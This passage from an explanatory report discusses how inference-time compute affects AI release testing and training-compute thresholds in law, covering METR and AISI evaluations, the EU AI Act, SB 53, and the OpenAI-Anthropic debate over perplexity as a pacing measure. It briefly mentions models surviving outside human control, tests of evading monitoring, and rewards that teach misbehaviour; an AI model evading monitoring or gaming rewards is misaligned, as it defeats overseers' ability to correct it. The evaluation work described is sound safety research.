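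On a set of hard mathematics problems, reinforcement learning accounted for 6 points and inference scaling for 28, or 82 per cent of the total, with reasoning up to 30 times as long. Inference scaling's share was 63 per cent on graduate-level science questions and 92 per cent on a mock AIME. Earlier work at Epoch AI put the share at about half. That work treated the newer model as using no extra reasoning when its thinking mode was off, although it still wrote about twice as much as the older one. Ord's method corrects for this, but it covers only one pair of models, and Ord acknowledges that using a straight line exaggerates the share when scores are close to zero or 100 per cent.

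Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that rising costs can mean that models are doing larger tasks. In the post described above, which distinguishes long tasks from poor returns, he proposes measuring cost as a share of what a human would charge for the same work. If a model completes a task twice as long for twice the money, that share has not changed, and Redwood Research does not count the gain as inference scaling. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for it.

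AISI's measurements of tokens against task length, described above, only partly support Greenblatt. The minimum number of tokens a task required rose no faster than the time a human needed for it, but as larger budgets extended the time horizon of existing models, the models' cost rose as a share of human cost.

Ord and Greenblatt were also writing about different things. Ord looked at the first step from ordinary models to reasoning models, and at short questions of fixed size, where 30 times the tokens means 30 times the cost for the same job. Greenblatt was writing about progress on longer and longer tasks. For a release test, how much a run costs matters more than why the cost has risen, and so far the cost is low. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, 14 hours of a hacker's time costs $700. The most expensive 50-million-token run that AISI described in March cost less than a tenth of that,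 although newer models may cost more per token.

### Proposals for a limit tied to a budget

Several researchers have proposed ways to account for spending in release tests. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI (and is not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*), argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. Like AISI, Brown wants evaluators to report capability curves. He also wants companies to revise their preparedness frameworks to allow for realistic high-compute use. The difficulty is deciding how much a determined user would realistically spend.

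Evaluators could test up to the budget they can afford and extrapolate the curve from there. AISI suggested this in March and is now developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. Such forecasts can be far off, as the elevenfold range in the example above shows, and the curve can also flatten or steepen beyond the last measurement. But direct testing is often affordable. At $130 per run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges would cost about $46,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. According to AISI, one recent model has already used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

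Long runs are harder to test than large parallel budgets. When o3 used 172 times the compute on ARC-AGI by taking more samples, the time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes. But an evaluator with only weeks before a release cannot complete a run that lasts a year, and if later steps build on earlier ones, splitting the work among many machines does not reproduce that run. The evaluator can only project what the run would achieve. Alternatively, the developer can limit how long users may run the model, but this works only while the developer controls access.

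AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped getting harder as the budget grows. This would keep evaluators from stopping too early, but a limit based on this plateau would have the same weaknesses as a limit based on any other.

METR's research note on metrics offers several ways to include cost in a capability result. The most direct is expenditure at a fixed score, the least money a model needs to reach a chosen score. Setting a cost limit for a dangerous task requires this number, which is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. Another is the expenditure horizon, the largest sum at which an agent does at least as well as a human given the same money. An attacker with less than that sum would do at least as well spending it on the model as on hired help. METR warns that the expenditure horizon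 is unstable when the curves of performance against spending have similar slopes for humans and agents, and that it does not exist when the agent does better at every budget. METR also recommends counting all costs, including any experiments the agent runs, and telling agents their budget in advance, since a worker with a week may plan differently from one with a day.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max limited the time horizon it expected by a given date, not for a given budget. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates for OpenAI's models, and started each projection before the release date in case OpenAI already had a similar model in-house by then. The 97.5th percentile of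 the projections gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable variants of the method would give a time horizon below 20 hours, which it judged too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own outside human control.

This approach accounts for improvements that no test at release could include. Its weakness is that it assumes the trend will continue, and METR said that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could disrupt the trend. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. The forecast would be difficult to check later with the same tasks, because its worst case was close to the longest horizon they could measure. When METR combined the best result of any agent on each task, the horizon came to about 10 hours, or about 15.5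 hours without the tasks it thought might be faulty.

A limit tied to a budget affects a release only if the company has decided what it will do when a model exceeds it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. These scores reflect written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Under such a threshold, a finding that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing an attack for $130 does not determine whether the company may release it. For the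 finding to affect that decision, the company would have to state in advance the success rate and the price at which it will add safeguards or hold the model back.

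## Whether training-compute thresholds still pick out the right models

Company safety policies like these let each developer decide which of its models need close attention. Lawmakers have to decide in advance for every developer, and most have used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Inference scaling weakens the case for these thresholds because a model can become more capable after training without any change in its training compute.

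### The thresholds in law

Training compute became the usual measure because, for years, models became more capable at a fairly predictable rate as they were trained with more of it. Regulators could therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models with the largest training runs. Developers can also estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Ord points out that a threshold also confines regulation to a handful of AI models.

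Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is classed as having "systemic risk", which gives its developer additional duties. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP together with a revenue test to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Because the European threshold is a tenth of the American ones, a change in technology can make one ineffective while the other still works.

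### How Ord's claim changed

Ord first made the case against these laws in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published that February. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is below every threshold above. If it used 10,000 times as much inference compute on a task, Ord argued, it might perform as well as a model trained with 10^27. The essay gives a rule of thumb for such comparisons, with every quantity in orders of magnitude:

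effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

Here the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which gives roughly 10^27 FLOP. According to the essay's abstract, rapid inference scaling would "derail the current paradigm" of governing AI through training compute.

In the October report, published by the research organisation GovAI, Ord kept the example but drew a milder conclusion. He changed a heading about "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds to one about complicating it, and wrote that the weaker link between training compute and capability was not necessarily a reason to abandon thresholds. Models with large training runs can use extra inference compute too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. Ord also gave more weight to plateaus.

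These reasons support using the threshold to rank models. If every model gains about equally from inference compute, those with the largest training runs remain the most capable, and regulators can still use a threshold to identify them. But they also use it to decide which models they can safely ignore. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that becomes able to help with a weapon is dangerous even if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help more.

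### What inference compute buys in place of training

Ord's factor of 0.7 is near the middle of a range published in 2023 by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, who estimated that a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more for inference. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the same tradeoff in public test results for newer models. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

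Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ruiloba Portilla then averaged the ten best scores in each group and estimated how many tokens models at each level of training compute needed to reach 70 per cent. Models at about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models at about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the first count is about 14 times the second, or about 1.2 orders.

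The table shows what each rate implies for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, assuming that it never reaches a plateau.

| Orders of inference per order of training | Training level matched with 10,000 times the inference | Inference needed to match 10^25 | Inference needed to match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Villalobos and Atkinson, low end) | 10^28 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1.16 (Ruiloba Portilla's token counts) | 10^27.5 | 14 times | 210 times |
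| 1.4 (Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate) | 10^26.9 | 25 times | 630 times |
| 1.43 (Ord's rule of thumb) | 10^26.8 | 27 times | 720 times |
| 2 (Villalobos and Atkinson, high end) | 10^26 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Tokens are an imperfect stand-in for compute. The Forethought essay describes a standard recipe for efficient training in which ten times the training compute goes with about three times as many parameters, so the smaller model uses about a third as much compute per token. Fourteen times the tokens would therefore take only four or five times the compute. The training figures are also rough, since most companies do not disclose them. Still, Ruiloba Portilla and Ord give almost the same rate of exchange between training and inference compute, and they disagree mainly about whether that exchange continues across four orders of magnitude.

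If the gains from inference compute level off early, only some thresholds would still pick out the right models. Suppose that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP stops improving after a hundredfold increase in inference compute. At a rate of 1.4, it would match a model trained with about 10^25.4 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

The Forethought essay argues that the exchange can go further, citing the fact that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute on ARC-AGI as o1-mini. But those are different models, so the gap does not show that either one could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase. The two o3 runs described in the previous section differed in compute by a factor of 172.

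Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that in every group, scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens, although that number has generally grown. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget, which supports Ord's October argument about ranking. The evidence for plateaus is weaker than it looks, because each point on these curves averages the best runs of several models. A drop at high token counts may mean only that the models that wrote the most were not the best ones. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, which Brown and colleagues found could keep solving more problems over thousands of attempts. In AISI's hacking tests, which followed one model at a time, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens.

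OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On some easier benchmarks, the smaller model gained more. Each model's rate of gain is estimated from only two settings of reasoning effort, but the pattern suggests that inference compute substitutes for training compute least well on hard tasks. That would make Ord's example less likely for the capabilities that worry regulators most.

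### Repairs and replacements

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos would count inference compute beyond a normal amount toward the threshold. Simply adding it to training compute would make almost no difference, because a model with a trillion parameters performs about 10^20 operations to generate 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. Lawmakers would have to weight the extra inference by its effect on capability, and the rates in the table are too uncertain for that. Ord objects in the Forethought essay that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A developer cannot know at release how much inference compute people will use, and if it publishes the weights, it may never find out.

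Another option is a lower threshold for reasoning models. Ord's example keeps 10^26 FLOP for models in general and adds a threshold of 10^24 for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference compute. This would cover gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, but not gpt-oss-20b, at about 5 × 10^23. Ord concedes that it would add complexity and blur the clear lines that make thresholds practical. Since most leading models now reason at length, the lower threshold would also soon be the only one that mattered. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a simpler threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心.

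Regulators could also set thresholds on tested capability, using tests that assume a large inference budget. This addresses the danger directly, but somebody still has to choose which models to test, and the results would depend on the budget, as described earlier. Ord writes that SB 53 does not allow such a change while the EU AI Act does. Under Article 51, the EU's AI Office can designate a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold. But officials first have to notice a model that the threshold did not flag.

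The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details the Act's requirements for the most advanced models, already tells developers to account for inference compute. This should improve the assessment of models those requirements cover, but it does not help regulators find models that should be covered and aren't.

A law could avoid the counting problem by covering every developer above a certain size and all its models, including those it keeps for internal use. SB 53's revenue test is a step in this direction. Such a law would miss a small company with a strong model, and Ord thinks inference scaling may make it easier for small companies to compete, because more of the cost of a capable system would come from running it and less from building it.

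The most modest proposal keeps the compute threshold as a first screen and uses further tests to determine which duties apply. This spares developers of harmless models unnecessary duties, but a screen set at 10^26 would miss the 10^24 model in Ord's example. A screen works better when the threshold is low and the first step takes little effort, such as a notification and a short set of tests. This approach seems the most workable of these options when combined with a power like the EU's to designate models below the threshold, though it depends on choosing a sensible budget for the tests.

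### When the extra inference goes into training

All of these remedies assume that the extra inference compute goes to users after release, but developers can also use it to train the next model. A developer can give a model a large inference budget to improve its answers, then train a new model to produce answers of that quality without the extra compute. The developer can then repeat the cycle with the new model.

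DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in this way. Its neural network guided a search through possible continuations, and training then taught the network to predict the moves the search favoured. After 40 days the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, against 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

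Computation of this kind counts as training compute under the EU AI Act, so it could push a model over the threshold. But Ord notes that the threshold brings oversight only once a developer places the model on the EU market, and until then a company could have a much stronger model without outsiders knowing. He added in October 2025 that no developer had been seen to make the full cycle work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds conditions favourable to it, since the cost of running one standard set of tests has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether anyone is doing it.

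Companies do have stronger models than the public can use. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models. According to 机器之心, the strongest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The charts do not show whether inference-boosted training produced the gap, and outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic chose to publish the scores.

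### Perplexity as another proxy

Anthropic released those charts in an argument with OpenAI about what developers should measure if they want to limit the pace of AI progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

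loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i, and perplexity = e^loss.

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts, on average, as well as if it had narrowed each token down to ten equally likely choices.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and publishes OpenAI's own figures as a first step. Developers could adopt common perplexity limits and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects better data and algorithms as well as larger training runs. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

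Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers could make it look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for a lower loss. A cap on loss would also push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

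OpenAI's models illustrate the first of the three drawbacks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but it also scored lower on Anthropic's index, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Kaplan attributes the mismatch to reinforcement learning, and none of the three drawbacks concerns inference compute. But o1 also writes much longer reasoning than GPT-4o, so inference compute probably accounts for part of the gap between those two models.

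Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but notes that it covers only pre-training, and that differences in data and in how models divide text into tokens make companies hard to compare. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers could still improve models through post-training and inference compute.

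Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's post, that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to fast progress in algorithms and expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single training run. The American thresholds now in force can therefore miss leading models even if Ord's argument about inference compute is wrong. The European threshold of 10^25 may still cover them, but not indefinitely. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years.

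Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI contributes to AI research. It also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. Testing finished models again requires deciding how much compute they may use during the test. According to 机器之心, Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration for its own index, but ran OpenAI's models in their public configurations. Part of any gap between the two companies' results may therefore come from this difference.
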